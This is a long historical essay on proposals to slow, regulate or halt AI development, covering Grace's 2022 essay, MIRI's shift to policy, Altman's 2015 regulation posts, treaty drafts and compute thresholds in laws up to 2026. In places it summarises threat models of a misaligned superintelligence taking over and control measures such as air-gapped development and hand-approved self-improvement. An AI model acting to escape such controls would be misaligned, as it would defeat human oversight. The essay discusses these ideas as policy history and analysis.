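Eight years after *Superintelligence*, Katja Grace, who led research at a small organisation called AI Impacts, argued that people worried about extinction had still hardly considered the obvious remedy of slowing AI development. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) described a conversation she had been hearing for years. Some people propose to save the world by designing a godlike, perfectly good AI, then give up after a decade and a half because it is hard. When someone suggests stopping the dangerous AI instead, they reply that coordinating so many people is unrealistic.

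She complained about double standards, which Yudkowsky had also applied in 2001 when he compared regulation with selective support. *Let's think about slowing down AI* adds that if people had given up on technical work as quickly as they did on policy, Yudkowsky would have noticed the obstacles in 2005 and quit.

Grace collected the reasons she had heard for not trying to slow AI down. Several were old: other countries would win the race, worldwide coordination was too hard, and regulators were too ignorant. By 2022 there was also a new one. People in AI safety had friends in the leading AI companies, and some thought that a campaign to slow those companies down would betray those friendships and lose the influence that came with them. Steven Byrnes, whom she quoted, expected such a campaign to fail and to make AI researchers see safety researchers as enemies and Luddites. The new reason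 cannot explain the choices of 1993 or 2001, when the companies did not exist, but it may have helped to sustain them.

She also suspected some motives that people are less likely to admit:

- A delay might cost people now alive their chance at a greatly extended life.
- Working out how to build a mind is a fascinating project, and stopping it is not.
- It is uncomfortable to obstruct other people's work.
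- People who love technology hate to look like Luddites.
- People treat any force above zero as unlimited, so that a regulation that misses one project is worthless and a delay that ends is no delay.

The last of these fits the early texts best. Yudkowsky rejected relinquishment because it would have to stop every developer on Earth, and he gave little attention to what a ten-year delay might be worth. But this was more than a bad habit of thought, because he believed that a single unfriendly superintelligence would be fatal and that delay made one more likely. Grace called her own diagnosis a weak guess and possibly unfair. The other motives are hard to test from published writing because few people publish them.

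Grace then questioned whether AI development is an arms race. In her simplest game, each of two players has ten units of wealth. Building AI costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has, so both build. When she added a 50 per cent chance that building destroys everything, she found that each player should do whatever the other does.

Her numbers can be used to find where the change happens. Let *p* be the probability that building destroys both players' wealth. If the other player holds back, building is worth

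9(1 − *p*) − 11*p* = 9 − 20*p*,

and holding back is worth 0, so holding back is better when *p* is above 45 per cent. If the other player builds, building is worth −1 − 10*p* and holding back is worth −10, so building is better until *p* reaches 90 per cent. Below 45 per cent there is an arms race, above 90 per cent nobody should build, and in between the answer depends on trust.

Grace reported that the median machine-learning researcher in a survey put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 to 10 per cent. In this game, that level of risk would lead to an arms race. But the game treats destruction as no worse than losing to a rival. If destruction is eight times as bad as losing, the first threshold drops from 45 to 10 per cent. Grace said she had made up the payoffs and claimed only that people should stop assuming a race without checking. She had also built a spreadsheet model in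 which one side's safety work partly protects the other. In one of her examples, the best response to a reckless rival was to spend everything on safety and let the rival win.

She pointed to human cloning and genetic modification as evidence that societies do hold technologies back, since countries have mostly avoided both without any explicit agreement. She also noted that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing 500,000 people a year. These examples weaken the claim that no valuable technology can be stopped, but none of these technologies offered a country military supremacy.

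Her unusual answer to the objection that regulators are ignorant was that slowing something down takes much less understanding than making it go well, and that badly written rules slow things down all the time. This addresses the view that regulation would have no effect, but not Yudkowsky's worry that Congress would outlaw the safe designs.

Replies to Grace were mixed. In the comments under *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave three reasons for doubt. First, computers and algorithms would keep improving during a pause, so a misaligned AI built afterwards might find it easier to take over. Second, restrictions would mostly hold back the careful companies. Third, he thought his limited resources would do more good if he spent them on alignment. Another commenter accepted most of Grace's arguments but still opposed a slowdown. Some readers thought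 the real obstacle was that scientists and officials were not convinced of the danger, which is a version of the dismissal explanation.

Grace's essay reports her impressions of the people she knew, not survey results, and she warned that she had only "a one-person window" into a large community. She acknowledged that people had seriously considered some forms of slowing down under other names, such as differential progress or later coordination. She complained that hardly anyone considered trying to slow AI now and calling it that.

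### What sociologists and critics found

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, asked how the community keeps itself going. They treated it as an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and examined four places where it does so:

- web forums and career advice;
- forecasts of AI progress;
- research papers on AI safety;
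- prize competitions.

They argued that these activities reinforce one another. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a university club, follow career advice on a forum, take a job building language models, and read safety papers from the same forum in the evenings. Members then carry the community's ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations.

This suggests how an early preference for technical work could have lasted. If the forums, career advice and prizes all come from people who think alignment is the main problem, newcomers will mostly learn to work on alignment. But most of what Ahmed and colleagues studied came long after the choices it might explain. SIAI preferred design in 2001, before effective altruism existed and before the FTX Foundation's Future Fund, a large donor, made the 2022 grants that Ahmed and colleagues described as an important boost. They also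 chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, so their study cannot show whether this one is more closed than other research fields.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) credits the study with a rich description of a community that relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks thinking alike, but notes that it sets no minimum standards for research. A reader on Less Wrong complained that the introduction never makes the main finding clear. In the podcast *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed traced much of the field's urgency to American fear that China will build AGI first. That explanation fits the 2020s better than the earlier period. Vinge described two states racing each other but didn't name them, and in 2001 Yudkowsky worried most about careless researchers and a hacker in a basement.

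In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru, who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres looked to ideology to explain why so many people want to build artificial general intelligence. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres traced these movements to eugenics and argued that their followers use the language of safety and of benefiting humanity to evade accountability. They wanted researchers to build systems that have defined tasks and that people can test for safety.

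Part of their evidence is a table that links people to the movements. Globaia, which published a simplified version of it, cautions that not everyone associated with an ideology holds all the views described, and that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to these ideas. Affiliation is weak evidence about an individual's motives. Among the early cases, James Hughes and Max More were both leading transhumanists, but they disagreed about regulation. Hughes, who ran the World Transhumanist Association, wanted transnational agencies with powers of surveillance, while More considered enforced relinquishment a nightmare.

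Their ideology does help explain who opposed a permanent ban. Good, Yudkowsky, Goertzel, Kurzweil and Bostrom all hoped that superintelligence would bring enormous benefits, and none of them wanted to give it up for ever. Joy and Langdon Winner, who did not share this hope, were the ones prepared to do without superintelligence. But Hibbard and Hughes wanted both the benefits and regulation, so wanting superintelligence does little to explain views on licences, inspections or a pause.

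### How strong is the claim of neglect?

People did think about policy. Between 2000 and 2014, writers proposed relinquishment, a compute limit with licences and chip locks, a federal review board, transnational agencies, machine-assisted arms inspections, public funding and a treaty with temporary prohibitions. People well known to SIAI made several of these proposals, and Hibbard argued for his on the SIAI supporters' mailing list.

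There is good evidence for a weaker claim, that policy proposals received little sustained work. Most were set out in one paper or a few pages, and hardly anyone worked out the details or revised a proposal in response to criticism. Only Hibbard's proposal used a number to specify which machines it covered. SIAI had advised against regulation, and no comparable organisation paid anyone to spend years improving a statute.

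Technical work was also badly neglected. SIAI had a handful of staff, and by 2006 Yudkowsky had given up on the proposals in his 2001 book. The technical and policy efforts were both very small, so a few more lawyers taking an interest could have changed the balance between them.

The size of the imbalance also depends on what counts as the field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the simplest definition, any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, is appealing but conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations tend to describe their work. By that definition, Hibbard's chip locks and Wilson's treaty were AI safety research, and the early field included more policy than its reputation suggests. A history that starts from SIAI and its successors will include less of it. Much of the easily available record, including the timeline by lukeprog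 and the survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy, comes from people who worked at or with those organisations, and it probably undercounts lawyers and officials who never joined the mailing lists.

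## How the discussion turned to governance after 2014

Some company leaders who read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* drew the opposite conclusion from the one SIAI had drawn in 2001. In March 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called on the United States and all other governments to regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence. In December he co-founded OpenAI, one of the companies now trying to build it.

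### Altman's two posts

Altman (2015), in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity. He argued that it could harm people without being evil if it pursued some other goal using resources they need, much as people kill bacteria by washing their hands without wishing them harm. He recommended Bostrom's book as the best thing he had seen on the subject.

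Altman, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, proposed a new agency and a regulation with five parts:

- Governments would look for any group that was training a superhuman machine or already getting help from one, and companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do.
- Beyond a certain point, developers would have to take precautions such as working on computers with no network connection, approving each round of self-improvement by hand and letting outsiders review some of the code.
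- The first superhuman machine would have to follow built-in rules. It could not harm humanity, it had to detect rival machines without acting against them, and otherwise it could have no effect on the world.
- Groups that complied would get generous public funding, especially for safety research.
- Governments would work out a longer-term plan for living with such machines, perhaps by merging people with them.

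The built-in rules are the kind of law that Yudkowsky had expected from Congress, and Altman took one of them from Asimov. Altman admitted that nobody knew how to implement them. If somebody did, the machine could report a rival but couldn't cure a disease, so its owner would badly want to loosen the rules. The demonstrations for regulators are more practical because an official can watch what a system does without judging its design, a task Yudkowsky had thought impossible.

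Altman also addressed the worry that regulation would let another country take the lead. He didn't think "a little bit of regulation" would cancel American companies' head start and concentration of talent. He expected the law to be enforced partly through funding, because most venture firms and large companies don't want to break major laws. His argument is a reasonable defence of light rules, but a rule that stopped a project for years could use up any head start.

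A news report that week had the headline *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015), which suggests that such calls were already becoming familiar. In his acknowledgements, Altman thanked seven readers of his drafts, including Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, who had debated regulation with Hibbard in 2012. He "especially" thanked Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. Bostrom's book and Muehlhauser are therefore documented links between the early circle and a businessman's call for regulation. Altman didn't say what any of his readers had contributed, and the proposals may be entirely his own.

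### Musk and the governors

On 15 July 2017 Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI with Altman, spoke to a meeting of American state governors. *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’* (Morris, 2017) describes him as unusually subdued. According to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, Musk said that regulatory agencies are usually set up years after bad things happen, following public protest and resistance from companies. He said society had survived this delay with cars, aircraft and drugs, but he thought that reacting to AI in the same way would be too late.

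Musk then said that competition pushes every company to build AI: "If your competitor is building an AI and you aren't, they will crush you." Vinge had argued that laws must fail because of the same pressure, but Musk used it to argue for a regulator who could tell all the teams to stop until it was safe to go on. If every team had to stop, shareholders could not complain that a rival was moving faster.

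Vinge and Musk reached different conclusions because Vinge assumed that some competitors would be beyond the reach of any law, while Musk was talking about companies, which an agency can regulate. But Musk's audience could regulate only the companies in their own states, and he said nothing about foreign ones. He also compared AI with aircraft, which inspectors can check against known engineering standards. AI had no such standards, and he didn't explain what would convince a regulator that a system was safe.

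### The Oxford group

Bostrom's institute paid people to work on policy for years, which no organisation in the field had done before 2014. A research group on the global politics of AI started at Yale in 2016, and a governance programme followed at Oxford in 2017. In 2018 Allan Dafoe, who taught international politics at Oxford, founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, within the institute.

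Three years later DeepMind offered Dafoe a senior job. The university told him he could not hold both positions, and GovAI became an independent non-profit. Dafoe is now Google DeepMind's director of frontier safety and governance. Other alumni have gone to governments, OpenAI, Anthropic, and think tanks such as RAND. The centre's affiliates include Eric Drexler, whose Foresight Institute drafted rules for self-copying machines in 1999.

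Through these careers, people who had studied the governance of superintelligence joined the organizations that make decisions about it. The careers also tied the field to the companies its members hoped to govern. In 2022 Grace described a reluctance to slow those companies down, and some of it came from friendships between people in the field and people at the companies.

### What Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn derived

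Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) made the group's most general statement about superintelligence in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, which they revised until 2018. They assumed that superintelligence would arrive this century, without examining whether this was likely, and asked what people who disagree about politics would then consider good policy.

Their method borrows the idea of a vector field, which is a map with an arrow at every point. Each point here is a political position, and its arrow shows which way someone who holds that position should move. If you now give economic equality some weight *X*, then in the special circumstances *Y* of a transition to superintelligence you should give it a new weight, *f*<sub>*Y*</sub>(*X*). The function *f* might add the same amount for everybody, so that a socialist and a libertarian would still disagree but would both care more about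 equality than before. The method is useful only if *f* has some such pattern, because otherwise it would just list a separate change for each ideology.

Bostrom and colleagues found twelve features that they thought a wide range of people should want more strongly than usual.

| Area | Desirable features |
|---|---|
| **Efficiency** | Quick progress to safe superintelligence; safety techniques that work at reasonable cost; the ability to take drastic global action if catastrophe would otherwise follow; little chaos |
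| **Allocation** | Some benefit for everyone exposed to the risk; generosity wherever it costs almost nothing; no needless upheaval in who holds wealth and power |
| **Population** | No mistreatment of digital minds that can suffer; control over how many new minds people create |
| **Process** | Wisdom and technical understanding; quick decisions, or a slower pace of development; laws and norms that can adapt |

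Their first argument for sharing the benefits is that everyone would bear the risk. If somebody builds a superintelligence, a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI is exposed to the risk of extinction without having agreed to it, so fairness requires that she also get a share of the gains.

They also had an argument for people who don't care about fairness. Nobody knows who will build superintelligence, and most people gain less from each extra unit of wealth as they get richer, so sharing works like insurance. For example, suppose ten countries are equally likely to win a prize of 100, and each country's welfare is the square root of what it receives. Gambling on the whole prize is worth

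0.1 × √100 = 1,

while an equal share is worth √10, or about 3.2. But a country that puts its own chance of winning at more than about 32 per cent would rather gamble. An agreement to share is therefore much easier to reach before anyone has a clear lead.

The generosity in the table depends on economic growth. To pay every person on Earth $40,000 a year out of 5 per cent of world output, the economy would have to be 50 to 75 times its size in 2017, which takes about six doublings. Income per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that rate six doublings would take about two centuries. Bostrom and colleagues cited Hanson's estimate that the economy might double every year or every month after cheap machine minds arrive. With growth that fast, it would hardly matter whether a rich state gave away 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent of its output, as long as it gave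 something.

Digital minds would also disrupt existing institutions. If a program can vote and copy itself, its copies can outvote human voters. A democracy would have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new persons, or let anyone who can pay for enough copies decide elections.

All of this concerns a question Hibbard raised in 2003, whom the machine would serve, though Bostrom and colleagues did not cite him. They thanked Hanson, Shulman, Drexler, Muehlhauser and Grace for comments, which links the paper to the early circle. They proposed no law or agency and left concrete policies to further research.

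Bostrom and colleagues did not rank their twelve features, which can conflict. Drastic global action might mean intensive surveillance, or a single authority with power over the whole world. They wanted such action only if a failure of coordination would otherwise be catastrophic, but whoever decides when that condition is met could use the same powers to stay in charge. They also left out any advice that would be bad if everyone followed it, such as attacking one's rivals first. The paper therefore offers little help to governments that want to know how to win the race, which are the hardest ones to persuade.

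### MIRI gives up on finishing first

MIRI took longer to turn to policy, and did so because its research had gone badly. Between 2017 and 2020 it concentrated on a new set of engineering projects. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led the institute, wrote that this effort had "largely failed", and a year later Yudkowsky said he could see no way out through hard work alone.

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories, including Musk. Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little. His *Time* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wanted a limit on the computing power that anyone could use to train an AI, which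 governments would lower as methods improved. He also wanted governments to track every specialised AI chip sold and be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike, even if the country that housed it had not joined the agreement.

Twenty years earlier, he had told Hibbard that no advocate of regulation could name an enforceable rule that would help. He was now asking for a limit on computing power and control of the chips, the two parts of Hibbard's draft that his objections had not ruled out. The resemblance is not evidence that he got these ideas from Hibbard.

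The airstrikes drew most of the attention. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, one defender of the article pointed out that Israel had bombed nuclear facilities in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a war. Another reader replied that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons. A third thought the plan made sense for someone who was 99 per cent sure of doom but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put the risk below 20 per cent.

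That last conclusion doesn't follow from a 20 per cent risk of extinction alone. If the threat of airstrikes would cut that risk to 15 per cent, and a nuclear war would be half as bad as extinction, the threat is worth making unless it raises the chance of nuclear war by more than 10 percentage points. The conclusion therefore depends on how much the threat would reduce the risk of extinction and how much it would raise the risk of nuclear war, and nobody in the discussion had good estimates of either.

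MIRI (2024) set out a strategy based on Yudkowsky's position. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. The main aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. If governments wouldn't agree to that yet, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described communication and policy change as the "new top priority".

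Bourgon gave two reasons for turning to policy work. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and the public had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on *Time*'s website for a week. At a Senate forum, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was. Bourgon still called policy work "very unlikely to save us", but he preferred it because everything else looked worse.

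Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, disagreed. She thought research was still the institute's main strength and wanted it to work on safety standards that regulators could use. For the next one to three years, she expected more from persuading AI companies than from substantial regulation. A reader objected that perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever developed an original approach to alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. He argued that their failure was weak evidence that the problem could not be solved soon. The objection is reasonable, but a small chance of a sudden breakthrough is a poor reason to let the AI race continue.

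In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's governance team followed it in November with a draft treaty. Scher and colleagues proposed that the United States and China lead a coalition that would limit the scale of AI training, restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, and let each side verify the other's compliance. They admitted that the political will for the treaty did not exist, and that it would give up useful technology, surrender the American lead, risk exposing secrets and create some opportunities for authoritarian governments.

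### Which premises changed

MIRI kept more of its 2001 reasoning than the reversal suggests.

| Premise | 2001 | 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Extra work to make AI safe** | At most a tenth of the programming for the rest of the project | Possibly thirty years or more |
| **Hiding a project** | Possible, eventually even for a lone hacker | Very hard while training takes over 100,000 chips |
| **Supply of chips** | Faster computers keep reaching everyone | A few firms control it, and at some steps only one |
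| **A ban that some people break** | Probably worse than none | Worth having, because it slows them down |
| **Restraint by one country** | Useless | Worth about six months |
| **Officials' ability to recognise a safe design** | None | None |
| **One unfriendly superintelligence** | Fatal to everyone | Fatal to everyone |

The estimate of the extra work needed for safety matters most. In 2001, Yudkowsky could ignore a careless competitor because skipping this work would save so little. In *Time* he wrote that AI had taken more than sixty years to reach its present state, and that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. A competitor who skips thirty years of work will win, so Vinge's argument about competition applied to MIRI's own plan to design the first AI carefully, just as it had always applied to a law in one country.

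The evidence about chips is newer. The most detailed account is *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Only a few firms, chiefly the Taiwanese company TSMC, can make advanced AI chips. These firms depend on lithography machines that weigh 200 tons, cost hundreds of millions of dollars and come only from the Dutch company ASML. A technologically advanced country would probably need over a decade to copy the whole supply chain.

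The chips are also hard to hide once installed. Each uses about as much power as an American home, so a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them needs as much electricity as a small city. A government could put the data centre inside a mountain, as the United States did with its Cheyenne Mountain command centre, but the generators there could run only about 10,000 chips and would burn roughly a tanker of diesel a day. A site with 200,000 chips would need twenty tankers a day, and their arrival would be visible from satellites.

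As early as 2003, Hibbard had noticed that only a few factories made fast chips. But nobody knew then that the leading systems would need so many of these chips, and Yudkowsky had expected that they would not.

The advantage may not last, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good systems with less computing power. If a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips now and the number halves every year, in seven years it will take fewer than 800, which a company could hide in an ordinary building. This is Yudkowsky's old argument that AI gets easier to build over time. In 2001 it was a reason for SIAI to build its own AI quickly, and now it is a reason for governments to sign a treaty soon. It is also why the draft restricts research as well as chips.

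The supplement also concedes that a ban on research "wouldn't stop everyone", but argues that lawbreakers would progress more slowly without money, publications or respectable colleagues. MIRI has therefore mostly dropped the all-or-nothing thinking that Grace criticized, although its treaty still aims to cover every country.

MIRI still believes that officials can't recognise a safe design, but that belief now supports a halt. It was a good objection to licensing, because a regulator has to judge that a particular system is safe enough before licensing it. During a halt, inspectors only have to count chips and check what they are being used for. The difficulty returns when somebody has to decide whether it is safe to end the halt.

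MIRI recognised this problem. Bourgon wrote that never developing superintelligence would be an enormous tragedy, but that regulators might struggle to tell when the danger had passed. He relayed Soares's suggestion that people should first copy human brains into computers or make themselves cleverer, because officials could more easily judge whether those projects had succeeded. Vinge had recommended something similar in 1993, but Bostrom had warned in 2014 that work on copying brains might be less safe than it looked.

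In the Less Wrong discussion *New report*, one critic said that the treaty had no good exit plan and would slow practical safety research. He wanted development to continue wherever a company could make a credible case that its system was under control. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* makes the related argument that alignment research can hardly be separated from capabilities research. For instance, some promising methods use one AI to criticise another's answers, and they work better with more capable AIs. The treaty would let people keep using existing systems, so this research could continue, but researchers could not test their methods on the stronger systems that worry them most. Whether that matters depends on whether people would survive the first failure of a stronger system.

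### Does superintelligence distract policymakers?

Other critics thought governments should spend less time on the subject. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, O'Shaughnessy (2023) wanted officials to ask whether superintelligence was taking attention away from existing problems, justifying costly policies, or keeping people out of the debate.

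He gave an example of each. In 2023 the White House negotiated voluntary commitments from AI companies, but these covered only future models more powerful than any then in existence. The companies took on few duties for the unreliable products they were already selling. A government that expected superintelligence soon might restrict chip sales to China too tightly. Requiring licences for training would make it hard for small firms and open-source developers to compete. When the National Security Council or the G7 takes up AI, the civil rights groups that know most about its everyday harms are left out of the discussions.

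O'Shaughnessy's harshest example was Altman, who told Congress in 2023 that his proposed licensing scheme was "not for what these models are capable of today". O'Shaughnessy thought Altman had used speculation about future machines to avoid questions about privacy and copyright. Altman had asked for rules on superhuman machines in 2015, before OpenAI existed, so he did not invent the concern to protect his products, though it may have had that effect.

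Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, extended the criticism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adopt new methods slowly. They would rather make society resilient to many kinds of harm than try to stop AI from spreading. They think trying to stop it would concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone more vulnerable when the controls failed. Brown and Duguid had given Joy a similar answer in 2000, and both answers depend on a soft takeoff.

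O'Shaughnessy also doubted that progress would continue, because developers might run out of good text and investors might tire of the cost. So far investors have kept paying, and the systems have improved a great deal since he wrote. His argument about attention is stronger, since a government can neglect present harms even if superintelligence is coming.

Scher and colleagues gave a partial reply, writing that a halt would also reduce mass unemployment, misuse and international instability, so people might support it without believing in a machine takeover. That is true of harms that grow as AI becomes more capable, but the treaty would leave existing systems running, so it would not help someone whom a biased program has already refused a loan. They also argued that a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable in any other industry. This will not persuade someone who thinks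 the chance is negligible, and that disagreement about the facts causes most of the dispute about priorities.

### Competition and the calls for restraint, 2024 to 2026

People still make the oldest argument against restraint, that others will go ahead anyway, and many of those who make it say they fear the technology. Scher and colleagues wrote that in 2024 Amodei and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, favoured racing ahead while slowing opponents down. They also cited Musk, who had asked for regulators in 2017 and signed the 2023 letter. He has since founded an AI company, xAI, and indicated in 2025 that he had joined the race because it would happen without him. O'Shaughnessy, who rejects most talk of superintelligence, also warned that licences could harm American competitiveness.

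Scher and colleagues at MIRI accepted the premise from which Musk had concluded that he should build AI, but they concluded that everyone must stop together. They estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without enforcing the agreement elsewhere, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps two years. They called this a collective action problem and cited the race model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had published in 2013. This is one of the clearest cases of a later proposal drawing directly on an early idea.

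Public calls for restraint grew broader in the meantime. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. The condition of public support recalls Langdon Winner's complaint to Congress in 2003 that nobody had asked the public. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and also Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

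Amodei himself moved somewhat in this direction in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed with the essay and promised OpenAI would do the same.

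Later that month, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord calls for internal controls and an outside auditor, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Each company therefore still has the incentive to hurry that Musk described to the governors, unless embarrassment from the auditors' reports outweighs the advantage of moving faster.

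The United States and China also agreed that September to hold regular talks on AI, and the United States announced a channel for reporting incidents. Such a channel could help build the trust that a treaty would need, but it does not require either country to limit its AI development. Washington called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported, while Beijing's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

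## Early proposals compared with the rules of 2023 to 2026

By December 2026, governments had enacted some form of two early proposals: duties that begin at a certain amount of computation, and controls on who can buy fast chips. European officials could also examine a company's AI model. But neither the European Union nor the United States required a licence to train one, and no treaty provided for inspections or banned superintelligence.

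A modern rule may resemble an old proposal because its drafters knew the proposal, because both were based on something older, or because people thinking about the same problem reached the same answer independently. Evidence of influence would be a citation, a drafting record, or a person who knew the old proposal and helped write the new rule.

### Compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has to test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. In July 2026 the EU postponed some other parts of the Act, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and that the EU has been able to fine their developers since August 2026.

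In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its main threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. Developers of models above it had to tell the government about their training plans and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but California adopted the same threshold in a law that took effect in January 2026, and New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses it. Illinois has a law as well, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

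The state laws may not survive in their present form. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes a December 2025 order directing a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. A White House letter also helped stop a Utah bill with a 10²⁶ threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would apply that threshold nationally. Its original text would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, but in November one of its two sponsors outlined a revision that would let stricter state laws stand. As of 2 December, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

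### From a rate to a total

Hibbard had set his limit of 2003 as a rate, 10¹⁵ operations per second, while Europe's threshold is a total. A machine running exactly at his limit, without a break, would reach the European total in

10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁰ seconds,

or about 317 years. A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, so about 1,160 such machines working together could do it in 100 days.

No computer of 2003 came close to that speed, but today each of those machines could be a single chip. Nvidia's H200, which is no longer its best chip, performs just under 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. In real training runs, chips fall well short of their rated speed because they wait for data and for one another. At 40 per cent of that speed, the job takes about 2,900 chips. A data centre with 100,000 of them would reach 10²⁵ operations in three days and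 10²⁶ in 29.

The comparison depends on the kind of arithmetic. In the more precise 64-bit arithmetic that the Earth Simulator used, an H200 performs about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations per second. That is a fifteenth of Hibbard's limit but still more than the whole Earth Simulator could perform. His draft doesn't specify which kind of "mathematical operations" it means, so a court would have had to decide whether his rule covered the chip.

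His chip locks would have caused more trouble. With *M* at 1,000, every chip faster than 10¹² operations per second would need a lock. Since 2023, Apple has sold phones with an AI processor that it rates at 35 times that speed.

Another difference is that a rate threshold applies to a machine, while a training total applies to a model. Officials can measure a machine's speed before anyone uses it, but Hibbard needed exemptions because the same machine might forecast the weather or train an AI. His draft allowed developers to avoid regulation by running copies of a model on small computers. They cannot escape the European duties this way, because the training total stays with the model. However, the total does not include the computation a model uses after training, when its owner may run thousands of copies or let it work on a problem for days.

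Biden's order set reporting thresholds for both total training computation and computing speed. Under the speed threshold, companies had to report any computing cluster in a single data centre that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training, if its internal network was fast enough. This was the same kind of limit as Hibbard's, but 100,000 times higher. At full speed, a cluster at this threshold would complete 10²⁶ operations in less than twelve days.

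### Why fixed thresholds age

As computation gets cheaper, more developers train models above any fixed threshold. If a company rents chips like the H200 for $2 an hour each and gets 40 per cent of their rated speed, training with 10²⁵ operations, the European threshold, costs about $14 million. If the price halves every two years, the same training costs $3.5 million after four. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than thirty models above that threshold by June 2025.

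Meanwhile, better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability, so capable models fall below the threshold. Raising the threshold would spare developers whose models have become ordinary, but it would also exempt more of the capable models built with efficient methods, so a legislature can't correct for both changes by adjusting the threshold alone.

The modern laws leave room for judgment instead. The European Commission can change the training-compute threshold, designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, or accept a developer's argument that a model above it poses no such risk. California applies its strictest requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

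American officials had seen such limits become outdated quickly before Hibbard wrote his draft. Export law already restricted sales of fast computers to countries such as China and Russia, with the limit set in operations per second. In January 2002, a year after the previous increase, the Bush administration raised the limit from 85 billion to 190 billion operations per second because ordinary computers kept getting faster.

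### Licences

The modern text closest to Hibbard's licensing scheme is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Its licensing provisions would be the first to affect most AI companies. Stan (2026) explained in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set rules. A company would then need a federal charter to build or sell such systems. Companies would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before any public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

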